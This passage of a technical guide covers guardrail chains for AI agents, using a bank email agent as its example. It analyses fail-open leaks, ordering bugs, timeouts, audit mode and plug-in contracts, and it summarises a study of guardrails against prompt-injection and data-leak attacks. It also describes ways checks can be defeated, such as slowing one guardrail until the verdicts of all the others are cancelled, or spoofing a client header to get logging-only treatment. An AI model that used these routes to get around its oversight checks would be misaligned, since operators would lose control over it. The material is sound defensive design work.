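3. Otherwise, if any guardrail returned `ask`, put all the questions to the customer at once.
4. Otherwise, send the email, and log any flags and any checks that failed open.

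The chain handles errors before questions because the customer's answer can't replace a missing check. Asking her to approve an email and then refusing to send it would annoy her.

### Why "modify" doesn't fit on the scale

The list has no entry for `modify`, and adding one wouldn't work. Suppose A returns `modify` and D returns `ask`. If `ask` ranks higher, the host discards A's change and shows the customer an email with the full account number. If `modify` ranks higher, the host masks the number but sends the email without asking her. The host should mask the number and then ask her. MAS-Guard avoids this problem because none of its four decisions changes the payload.

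Blocks compete with each other, since one is enough to stop the email and any further block adds only a reason. The host can therefore take them in any order. Edits accumulate, and their order can matter. Suppose A masks every eight-digit number, and a mutator F adds a footer with the bank's phone number:

```
A, then F:  Fees on account ****8826 came to 31.50. Questions? Call 20554100.
F, then A:  Fees on account ****8826 came to 31.50. Questions? Call ****4100.
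```

Both guardrails work correctly in both cases, but only one of the emails is useful. The host therefore has to keep track of two things during a chain, the current payload and the verdicts so far:

```python
async def run_chain(payload, mutators, validators):
    verdicts = []
    for m in mutators:
        v = await call(m, deepcopy(payload))
        verdicts.append(v)
        if v.outcome == "modify":
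            payload = v.payload
        elif stops(v):
            return combine(verdicts), payload

    checks = [call(g, deepcopy(payload)) for g in validators]
    verdicts += await asyncio.gather(*checks)
    return combine(verdicts), payload
```

Here `call` turns a crash or timeout into an error outcome, `stops` is true for a block or for an error that fails closed, and `combine` applies the four rules, treating `modify` like `allow`. If the combined decision is to stop, the host discards the edited payload except for the copy it needs for the log.

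An edit can also cause a later validator to block the output. Suppose the tax department requires the full account number in certain letters. A masks the number, and the validator blocks the letter with the feedback "Include the full account number." The agent adds the number, A masks it again, and so on until the retries run out. No combining rule can fix this, because the two policies contradict each other. The host can at least make the cause easy to find by logging A's reason code next to the validator's.

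### The bank's chain in three cases

In the following traces, A runs first, and then B, C and D run in parallel. Every check has a deadline of 800 ms and no retries. B, C and D fail closed for emails.

**All four guardrails work.**

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The host calls A with the original email |
| 5 ms | A returns `modify`, and the host calls B, C and D with the masked email |
| 15 ms | C returns `allow` |
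| 125 ms | B returns `allow` |
| 605 ms | D returns `allow`, and the host sends the masked email |

**B times out.**

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 ms | The host calls B, C and D with the masked email |
| 15 ms | C returns `allow` |
| 605 ms | D returns `allow` |
| 805 ms | B reaches its deadline, and the host stops the email |

If B failed open, the host would send the masked email at 805 ms based on the other two verdicts. If C had blocked the email at 15 ms, the host could have stopped there, and B's timeout would have made no difference.

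**A crashes and fails open.**

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 ms | A crashes, and the host calls B, C and D with the original email |
| 12 ms | C returns `allow` |
| 122 ms | B returns `allow` |
| 602 ms | D returns `allow`, and the host sends the email with the full account number |

Each of the three verdicts is correct. The content is harmless, the recipient is on the list, and the customer did ask for the email. But the number has gone to the accountant and, 600 ms earlier, to the company that runs B. An operator who set A to fail open may have considered the accountant but not that company.

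The local check for eight-digit numbers that backs up A also has to be in the right place:

| Setting for A | What B's provider receives | What happens to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Nothing | The host stops it |
| Fail open | The full number | The host sends it with the full number |
| Fail open, number check just before sending | The full number | The host stops it |
| Fail open, number check between A and B | Nothing | The host stops it |

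For this email, the last arrangement has the same result as failing closed, but it still lets emails without an account number through.

The right failure setting for a guardrail therefore depends on what comes after it. A mutator should fail closed, or be followed by a local validator, if any later guardrail must not receive what the mutator removes. If the bank's chain had only local guardrails at first, letting A fail open might have been acceptable, but adding B a month later would have made that setting unsafe without any change to A. The host could detect this at startup if operators marked each guardrail as local or remote.

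In IBM's starter sample configuration, the filter for personal data is in "permissive" mode, so text passes through unmasked if the filter fails. In the production sample, the filter blocks on errors and runs before an outside moderation service. An operator would only have to copy the starter setting into the production chain for unmasked text to reach that service whenever the filter crashed.

In audit mode, the host never applies A's change, so B receives the original of every email, even when A works perfectly. The bank should therefore test A in audit mode either before connecting B or with invented account numbers.

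A also masks only the email, so if the host sends D the whole conversation as context, the account number is still in it. That may be acceptable if D and the agent run on models from the same provider, since that provider already has the number, but it would be another leak if D ran elsewhere.

### What a longer chain costs

Suppose A, B, C and D wrongly block 1%, 2%, 0.5% and 3% of harmless emails. If their mistakes are independent, a harmless email passes all four with a probability of:

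> 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.97 ≈ 0.936

So the chain wrongly blocks about 6.4% of harmless emails, more than twice the rate of its worst guardrail, D. The independence assumption matters less here than one might expect. If no two guardrails ever wrongly blocked the same email, the rate would be 6.5%, the sum of the four rates. If D also wrongly blocked every harmless email that the others did, the rate would be 3%.

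The chance of a wrong block also grows with the number of calls in a task. If an agent makes five calls that each go through such a chain, and the mistakes are again independent, at least one call is wrongly blocked in 28% of harmless tasks.

Errors add up in the same way. If each of four guardrails fails independently on 0.1% of calls, at least one fails on 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4%. At a million calls a day, with every guardrail failing closed, the chain refuses about 4,000 calls because of errors, compared with 1,000 for a single guardrail. But independence is less plausible for errors, because guardrails often share a network, a server or a provider. If all four always failed together, the rate would stay at 0.1%. A chain that fails closed would then refuse fewer calls, but one that fails open would leave 1,000 calls a day with no check at all, instead of about 4,000 that each miss one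 check.

The time depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Time |
|---|---|
| All four in sequence | 5 + 120 + 10 + 600 = 735 ms |
| A, then B, C and D in parallel | 5 + 600 = 605 ms |
| A, then C, then B and D in parallel | 5 + 10 + 600 = 615 ms |

Running everything after A in parallel saves only 130 ms, because D takes most of the time. The third arrangement is probably best for the bank. It takes 10 ms longer, but if C blocks an email, the host doesn't pay for D or send the text to B's provider.

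A longer chain should catch more violations in return for these costs, but how many more depends on whether the guardrails look for the same thing. Suppose the bank had three independent classifiers for harmful content. Each misses 10% of harmful emails and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones:

| Rule | Harmful emails missed | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 10% | 2% |
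| Block if any of the three blocks | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Block if at least two block | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes improves on a single classifier in both columns. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice. But voting would be a serious error for the bank's chain, because only C compares the recipient with the allow-list, and B and D would outvote it on the emails it is meant to stop.

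The bank can reduce wrong blocks by running only the guardrails that apply to each event. MAS-Guard has three guardrails inside each agent, one for user messages, one for tool results, and one for tool calls that could change something. At most one of them runs on any event, and none runs on a tool call marked as read-only.

### How well a combined set of guardrails works

Kachuee and colleagues tested their framework on 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks from six benchmarks. Four of these (ACIArena, TAMAS, AgentLeak and OmniLeak) involve several agents working together, while OverThink and Agent Security Bench (ASB) involve a single agent. The attacks include hidden instructions, leaks of private data and malicious tools.

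Besides the three guardrails inside each agent, which run on a separate language model, the framework checks messages between agents. Ordinary code checks the route, the format and the agent's permitted capabilities. Semantic checks, which mostly use a model, compare a message with a written description of what each agent may do. The researchers ran everything with three different agent models:

| Agent model | Attacks that succeed, without → with | Relative cut | Harmless tasks completed, without → with |
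|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% → 4.8% | 82.3% | 50.0% → 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% → 4.2% | 86.3% | 50.7% → 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% → 8.8% | 71.5% | 59.0% → 58.4% |

The last column combines different measures, including the share of required tools that an agent used. The researchers count usefulness as preserved if the score stays above the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent. All three models meet this criterion, but it is fairly lenient. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the limit is about 47.9%, so a loss of two percentage points would still have passed. The criterion still separates the framework from some rivals. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the ToolSafe guardrail cut successful attacks to 10.6%, but the score on harmless tasks fell to 40.5%.

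The overall reduction in attack success also depends heavily on one benchmark, OverThink, which accounts for more than a third of the attacks. An OverThink attack succeeds if it makes the agent use at least twice as many reasoning tokens as usual, which wastes money but doesn't leak data. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the framework reduced the success rate of these attacks from 34.5% to zero. Without OverThink, the overall reduction for that model would be about 68% instead of 82%, which is still large.

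To find out what each layer contributed, the researchers switched layers on and off with GPT-5.6-Terra:

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Code checks between agents | 26.4% |
| Semantic checks between agents | 21.7% |
| Guardrails inside agents | 7.8% |
| Guardrails inside agents and code checks | 7.7% |
| Guardrails inside agents and semantic checks | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

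Most of the protection came from the guardrails inside the agents, particularly on the two single-agent benchmarks. Adding semantic checks helped where the problem was who was allowed to receive which information. On AgentLeak, for example, it lowered the rate of successful attacks from 10.2% to 4.4%. In one TAMAS case, an attacker turned a request about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The guardrails inside the agent permitted it. The code checks also permitted it because the route and format were valid, but the semantic check blocked it.

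These figures allow a rough check of whether the layers work independently. The guardrails inside the agents leave 29% of the original successes, and the semantic checks leave 80%. If the layers were independent, together they would leave about 23%, or 6.2% of all attacks. The measured figure is 5.1%, so the layers seem to block the same attacks slightly less often than chance would predict. This supports combining guardrails that look for different things.

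The code checks contributed little because most of these benchmark attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, which left little for the checks to catch. The bank's C, also a code check, would stop any email to an address outside its list.

The semantic checks had an advantage that most deployments won't have. The researchers wrote their policies using each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, and the AgentLeak policies listed exactly which data the agent could share in each case. They also rebuilt OmniLeak themselves because its data was not available. A bank with vaguer policies would probably get weaker results.

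The tests also did not include a user who could answer a request for confirmation. The host withheld any action that needed one, so "confirmation" had the same effect as "block". Real customers would approve some harmless actions, which would raise the score on harmless tasks, but they would probably approve some harmful ones too.

The framework also fails open as a whole. If the checks on an event exceed their shared deadline (45 seconds in the tests), the host cancels those still running and lets the event through. A designer who copies this should still enforce any block returned before the deadline. Otherwise, an attacker who can slow down one guardrail can cancel the verdicts of all the others.

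In one of the harmless cases, a wrong block led to a further mistake later in the pipeline. A user asked for an email with a list of departments. AgentDoG-1.5, another guardrail in the comparison, allowed the database query but blocked the internal message that carried the result. The agent responsible for emails then sent one saying that the data was unavailable. If the bank's host blocks the fee lookup's result, it should also hold back any email that depends on that result until the agent has told the customer what went wrong.

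## Writing the plug-in contract and testing against it

Suppose an outside vendor offers the bank a fifth guardrail, E, which looks for links to fraudulent websites in outgoing emails. E removes a bad link if the email still makes sense without it, and blocks the email otherwise. The vendor's developers have never seen the bank's host, and the bank's developers may never see E's code. Both teams need a contract that sets out what the plug-in and the host each do.

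### What the plug-in's author promises

The author promises that the plug-in will:

1. Declare its checkpoints and whether it can change the payload. Without this, the host may call E where there is no email to check, or run it after the validators, so that they approve a text E then changes.
2. Return only valid verdicts, and report an error when it can't finish. Otherwise an outage of E's link database looks like an afternoon without bad links.
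3. Answer within its declared deadline. Otherwise customers wait for E, or their emails leave unchecked if E fails open.
4. Keep no hidden state between calls. Otherwise the same email may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, and nobody can reproduce the difference.
5. State its version and where it sends data. Otherwise the bank can't find the code behind a decision, and doesn't know that E has to run after redactor A.

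Most of this fits in a manifest, a short file that the host reads before it loads the plug-in:

```yaml
name: link-check
version: 1.4.0
interface: 2
checkpoints: [before_tool]
verdicts: [allow, modify, block]
may_edit: [/arguments/body]
deadline_ms: 200
max_payload_bytes: 262144
stateful: false
sends_data_to: [links.vendor.example]
```

The manifest for ContextForge, IBM's gateway, contains much of the same information. It lists the plug-in's hooks, its version, the gateway versions it works with, a rough latency class, and whether it keeps state between requests. It has no field for whether the plug-in modifies payloads. It can declare that a plug-in needs outside services, but not which ones. IBM plans to add a permission that limits outgoing network traffic to particular hosts and ports, which would let the gateway enforce what E's manifest only declares.

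A plug-in that declares checkpoints it doesn't need can also slow down the whole gateway. ContextForge has a faster path for tool calls, written in Rust, which doesn't support checks on tool results. If any plug-in registers for the tool-result checkpoint, every tool call takes the slower Python path.

A well-meaning plug-in author can easily break the second promise. IBM's sample plug-in in TypeScript sends text to OpenAI's moderation service. If that request fails, the sample catches the error, notes it in the metadata and returns "continue". The sample also declares the mode `enforce`, in which ContextForge blocks a request when a plug-in has an error, but the gateway never receives the error, so the author has in effect overruled the operator.

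Some guardrails need state, such as a limit of ten emails a day. Their authors should declare it and keep it in a store that every copy of the plug-in shares. If the bank runs three copies and each keeps its own count, a customer could send up to 30 emails. Decisions made without state are also easier to check later. WorkOS describes a project, asqav-mcp, that signs every decision so that an auditor can replay it months later and get the same result. This works because no language model takes part in the decision, so D can't offer it even without state.

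### What the host promises

In return, the host's developers promise that the host will:

1. Give each plug-in the complete payload, as a separate copy. If the host cuts a long email short, E approves a text that it has only half read.
2. Carry out every valid verdict, unless the operator has overridden it. Otherwise the log shows blocks for emails that went out.
3. Contain crashes. Otherwise a bug in E stops the chat for every customer.
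4. Call plug-ins in a stable order. Otherwise the same email may have a different outcome after an unrelated change.
5. Write a log entry for every run. Otherwise nobody can distinguish a check that passed from one that never ran.

If the host passes a plug-in its own object instead of a copy, the object is aliased, and any edit the plug-in makes also changes the host's version. IBM's sample filter for personal data works this way, writing the masked text straight into the payload it receives. Nobody may notice in normal use, because the host wanted the masked text anyway. But if an operator is only testing the filter and the host ignores its answer, an email would still go out with a number masked, while the log would record no change by the host.

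The sample validator in the Go implementation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) interceptor proposal shows why the host has to contain crashes. The validator panics if the payload isn't of one particular type, and in Go an uncaught panic ends the whole program. It also ignores JSON parsing errors. If the payload isn't valid JSON, the tool's name stays empty, so a rule against a tool called `dangerous_tool` wouldn't match.

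LiteLLM's developers had to fix an unstable guardrail order. According to the documentation, editing a guardrail, even just its description, "no longer reorders guardrail execution". If one guardrail masks a text and another blocks it, their order can decide whether the text goes through masked or is blocked, so before the fix an administrator who corrected a typo could have changed what customers were allowed to send.

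LiteLLM can also return its list of guardrail runs to the client, with each guardrail's name, status, start and end times, and duration. The list is empty if no guardrail ran, so a test can detect a check that someone forgot to switch on. LiteLLM replaces matched text in these records with "[REDACTED]". Streamed responses don't include the list, so the bank would have to rely on the host's log for those.

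### Inside the host, in a sandbox or as a remote service

How many of these promises the bank has to take on trust depends on where the plug-in runs.

| | Inside the host | In a sandbox | As a remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time it adds | Under 1 ms, by IBM's estimate | Little, unless it makes a web request | 10 to 100 ms, by IBM's estimate |
| If it hangs | It may stall the host | The sandbox stops it | The host stops waiting |
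| If it crashes | It may take the host down | One check fails | One check fails |
| What it can read | Everything the host's process can | Whatever the host passes in | Whatever the host sends |
| Who receives the data | Nobody, unless the code sends it | Nobody, unless the script sends it | The service's operator, every time |

In ContextForge, a "native" plug-in runs inside the gateway's own process. The figure of under 1 ms comes from IBM's *Plugin Framework Architecture*, an older description of the gateway, and is best read as an order of magnitude. ContextForge catches exceptions from native plug-ins and gives each plug-in 30 seconds to finish. But IBM's published code for the time limit uses a Python function that can interrupt a plug-in only while it is waiting for something, such as a reply from a server. A native plug-in that spends a minute on a badly written search pattern never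 waits, so the limit can't interrupt it, and other requests in the same process are held up.

LiteLLM's sandbox for short scripts runs an ordinary script on a separate thread and checks the time budget on every pass through a loop, so even an endless loop stops at the deadline. The budget also covers any code that runs when the script loads. A designer who copies this approach should also test a slow search pattern, because it runs inside a single call and never reaches the next loop check.

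The scripts can't import libraries, open files or execute text as code. They can use only the functions that LiteLLM provides, such as pattern matching, JSON parsing and web requests. LiteLLM blocks web requests to private addresses and to the address where cloud machines can fetch their own credentials. It also checks each redirect, since a public address could forward the request to an internal one.

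These rules protect the gateway and the network around it, but they don't keep the payload private. A script receives the text and the user and team identifiers, and can send them to any public address. If outsiders write scripts for the bank, the bank should restrict outgoing traffic at its firewall or review the scripts before loading them.

A remote service protects the host best but exposes the most data. In ContextForge, an external plug-in is a separate MCP server, which developers can write in any language. The gateway can also run such a plug-in as a local program and exchange data with it through standard input and output. A plug-in crash then can't take the gateway down, and the payload doesn't have to leave the machine. This may be the best option for E if the vendor will ship its list of fraudulent sites. E is a mutator and has to finish before B, C and D start, so its full running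 time adds to the customer's wait. As a remote service, it might add 60 ms to the chain's 605 ms.

A and C belong inside the host because they are short, the bank wrote them, and A has to read the account numbers that should be hidden from everyone else.

### A conformance suite

A conformance suite is a set of tests that anyone can run to check whether a program follows a contract. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) working group may eventually supply one for interceptors, but its charter lists a command-line tool for calling and testing interceptors only as an idea. For now, designers have to write their own suites.

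| Test | Injected condition | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed verdict | E returns "allow" together with a changed email | The host records a guardrail error and applies E's failure setting |
| Timeout | E takes twice its deadline | The host moves on at the deadline, other requests keep their normal speed, and a late verdict goes only to the log |
| Crash | E raises an exception on one email | The host records an error for that email, and the next one gets a normal verdict |
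| Double call | The host sends the same check twice | Both answers agree, and any counter goes up by one |
| Oversized payload | The email is one byte over E's declared limit | The host refuses it without calling E or cutting it short |
| Block during streaming | The violation arrives in the last chunk | No part of the violation reaches the client, and the stream ends with a recognisable error |
| Edit with the wrong length | E receives four texts and returns three | The host applies none of the edit and records an error |
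| Edit in place | E changes its copy of the email and returns "allow" | The email leaves unchanged |
| Dead dependency | The tester cuts E off from its link database | E reports an error, never "allow" |

The double call and the dead dependency test the plug-in. Most of the others test the host, and for those the bank needs a plug-in that misbehaves on command:

```python
async def faulty_check(payload, context):
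    args = payload["arguments"]
    fault = args["subject"]
    if fault == "crash":
        raise RuntimeError("test")
    if fault == "wait":
        await asyncio.sleep(60)
    if fault == "spin":
        while True:
            pass
    if fault == "contradict":
        return {"verdict": "allow", "payload": payload}
    if fault == "edit":
        args["body"] = "changed"
    return {"verdict": "allow"}
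```

The subjects "wait" and "spin" both make the plug-in miss its deadline, but a host can pass the "wait" test and still hang on "spin", for the same reason that applies to ContextForge's native plug-ins. The bank should keep this plug-in out of production, because a customer could stop the host by typing "spin" as a subject.

The double-call test checks that a retry is safe, but it doesn't test idempotence. An example mutator in the Go implementation adds the prefix "[audited]" to the text of every tool result. It passes the double-call test because the same input gives the same answer both times, but running it on its own output adds a second prefix unless it first checks for an existing one. The bank should therefore also run `check_idempotent` on every mutator.

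When testing oversized payloads, the bank should also include a long email in a non-Latin script and a long tool result. In IBM's published code for its 1 MB limit, the gateway counts the characters in a payload's arguments, not the bytes. A Japanese character usually takes three bytes, so a Japanese email of almost 3 MB would pass. The gateway doesn't measure payloads without arguments, such as a tool's result.

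A plug-in can pass its own tests and still break the contract. IBM's sample test for its filter checks that the request continues and that the masked social security number appears in the result, and the filter passes. But the filter also reports how many pieces of personal data it found, and in the sample code this count is always zero because the code never adds anything to the list it counts. An operator who relied on the count to decide whether to keep the filter would switch it off. The test would also pass if the filter had edited the host's original. Two more lines would catch both problems, one to check the count and one to compare the original with a copy made beforehand.

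Tests of output checks need an answer that contains a known violation, and a real model won't reliably produce one. LiteLLM lets a tester put a fixed answer in the request, and the gateway uses it instead of calling the model. This makes the streaming and masking tests repeatable and avoids model fees.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Passing the suite shows that E follows the contract, but E could still block half of the bank's harmless emails. To check for this, the bank can first replay last month's `send_email` calls through E, each with its original context, and store the verdicts. This sends no emails, because the bank calls only the guardrail, not the tool.

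Replay is quick, and the bank can repeat it after every change to E's settings. It has three weaknesses. If E is a remote service, replay sends a month of customers' emails to the vendor, so the bank should use the text after A has masked it, or invented emails in the same style. A check that depends on a list or the time of day will apply the current list or time to old emails unless the bank restores the original values. And a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a block, because the recording contains no block.

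### Running a guardrail in audit mode

In audit mode, the host runs a guardrail on live traffic and records its verdict without acting on it. LiteLLM's `logging_only` mode does this, and its log includes verdicts that would have blocked the request.

By default, LiteLLM doesn't scan the response if a guardrail would have blocked the request, which can distort the results. Suppose B would have blocked 30 of 3,000 messages. The log then has no verdict on the 30 answers, which come from the conversations where a bad answer is most likely. The setting `logging_only_continue_on_input_failure` makes LiteLLM scan the response even then. LiteLLM also limits how many of these scans run at once, how long each may take and how many may wait in the queue, so the bank should compare the number of verdicts in the log with the number of requests.

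These scans run in the background, so customers don't notice if E is slow. The bank should check the recorded durations before it makes anyone wait for E. If 2% of runs took longer than the declared 200 ms, E's failure setting would apply to 2% of emails once enforcement began.

### An observer type or an audit mode?

Members of the MCP working group disagreed over how to provide for this. Degiorgio's revision replaced the separate observer type with an audit mode, while Pedersen defended the observer type.

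WorkOS, which still described the draft with three types in July 2026, gives a practical argument for a separate observer type. The host sends the observer a copy of the payload and carries on without waiting, so a slow or broken logger can never cause a tool call to fail. A separate type also makes this permanent, whereas if observation is only a mode, one wrong word in a configuration file could turn a logger into a check that blocks. A plain logger also records emails without judging them. As a validator in audit mode, it would have to report every email as valid, which would inflate the bank's pass rates.

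On the other side, Degiorgio cited the overlap with OpenTelemetry and the fact that a mutator in audit mode can show a change without applying it. An observer in the older draft can't do that because it reports only that it recorded something, plus some metrics. MCP Hangar calls these unapplied changes "shadow mutations". They would let users try out policies before applying them, but were still a planned feature in May 2026.

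The audit mode is probably the better way to introduce a new guardrail, because the bank tries out the same code that will later do the blocking. With a separate observer type, E's vendor would have to write one plug-in for the trial and another for real use, and the bank's figures would describe only the first. Pure logging, such as sending copies to the fraud team, can go through the host's own log.

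An audit mode is only useful if the operator controls it. In the Go implementation's sample, the validator's author sets the mode to "enforce" in the plug-in's own code. The bank's host should treat that setting as a suggestion and start every new plug-in in audit mode.

### How many audited calls are enough?

Suppose E runs in audit mode on n emails and makes no false block, meaning that it never returns `block` for a harmless email. The true rate of false blocks, p, could still be above zero. If the emails are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

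> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 emails and no false blocks, the bound is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. The bank has to read only the emails that E would have blocked, because only those can be false blocks. If E would have blocked 30, someone has to read 30 emails instead of 3,000.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the traffic. If E checked a million emails a day, it could still refuse 1,000 harmless ones. To lower the bound to 0.01%, or 100 a day, the bank would need 30,000 emails without a false block.

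One or two false blocks don't have to end the trial, but they raise the number of emails it needs:

| False blocks found | 95% upper bound | Emails needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | About 6,300 |

The bank should fix the number of emails in advance. If it keeps extending the trial until the figures look good, the bound no longer holds.

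Emails are often not independent. If the 3,000 come from 600 conversations, and E nearly always gives the same verdict throughout a conversation, the sample is worth closer to 600 independent emails, and the bound rises to 0.5%. A random sample over several weeks is also much better than 3,000 consecutive emails. At a million emails a day, 3,000 arrive in under five minutes, and a sample taken on one Tuesday morning won't include the statements that customers forward at the end of the month.

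Audit mode reveals far less about the violations a guardrail misses. If 0.1% of emails contain a fraudulent link, a sample of 3,000 has about three. Even if E caught all three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63%. The bank therefore needs a separate set of emails with known bad links. If the set has 300 emails and E catches them all, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, though only for links like those in the set.

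### Moving to enforcement

The bank can switch E on for a small share of customers first, chosen by their verified identity so that each customer always gets the same treatment. The bank can learn how agents and customers react to a block only at this stage. If complaints rise, an operator should be able to return E to audit mode by changing one setting, without a new release of the host.

LiteLLM supports partial enforcement in several ways. An operator can block bad requests while only recording verdicts on responses. With a paid licence, an operator can also assign guardrails to particular access keys, or set the mode by the client program's name, so that the guardrail only logs one program's requests but can block all others. Choosing the mode by name is unsafe as a security boundary because the name comes from a header that the client writes. Anyone who copied the exempt program's header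 would also have their requests logged rather than blocked.

### Versioning the contract

The `interface: 2` line in E's manifest specifies which edition of the contract E follows. The host should refuse to load a plug-in whose edition it doesn't support, and should support the old and new editions together for a while so that five vendors don't all have to release an update on the same day. In the older MCP draft, each interceptor can declare the lowest and highest protocol versions it works with.

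Version numbers catch changes in format more reliably than changes in behaviour. ContextForge lets operators attach conditions to a plug-in:

```yaml
conditions:
  - tenant_ids: ["retail"]
    tools: ["send_email"]
```

Before version 1.0.0-RC3, the plug-in ran if either line matched. Since then, both have to match:

| Call | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer, `send_email` | Runs | Runs |
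| Retail customer, fee lookup | Runs | Doesn't run |
| Business customer, `send_email` | Runs | Doesn't run |

The file is valid under both versions, so an upgrade would remove the check from business customers' emails without an error message. IBM marks this as a breaking change and supplies scripts for checking old configurations. Listing a range of supported versions in the plug-in's manifest wouldn't help much, because the conditions are in the operator's configuration.

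A host can also change what it sends. Since version 1.103.0, LiteLLM has included the main system prompt when it scans requests in Anthropic's format. An attack filter could then start blocking harmless requests, with no change to the filter or its settings. After every upgrade, the bank should rerun the conformance suite and replay a fixed set of emails, including some that each guardrail has to block.

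The plug-in's own version matters just as much. The result from 3,000 emails applies to E 1.4.0, and a remote vendor can replace that version overnight. The contract should require E to state its version in every answer, and the host should alert an operator when it changes. This check relies on the vendor reporting the version honestly. For plug-ins that run on the operator's own machines, IBM plans digital signatures, which would let the gateway verify that the code is what the vendor published.

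When the vendor offers E 1.5.0, the bank can keep 1.4.0 enforcing and run 1.5.0 in audit mode on the same emails. If the two versions disagree on 14 of 3,000 emails, a reviewer can read those 14 and decide whether the new version is better.
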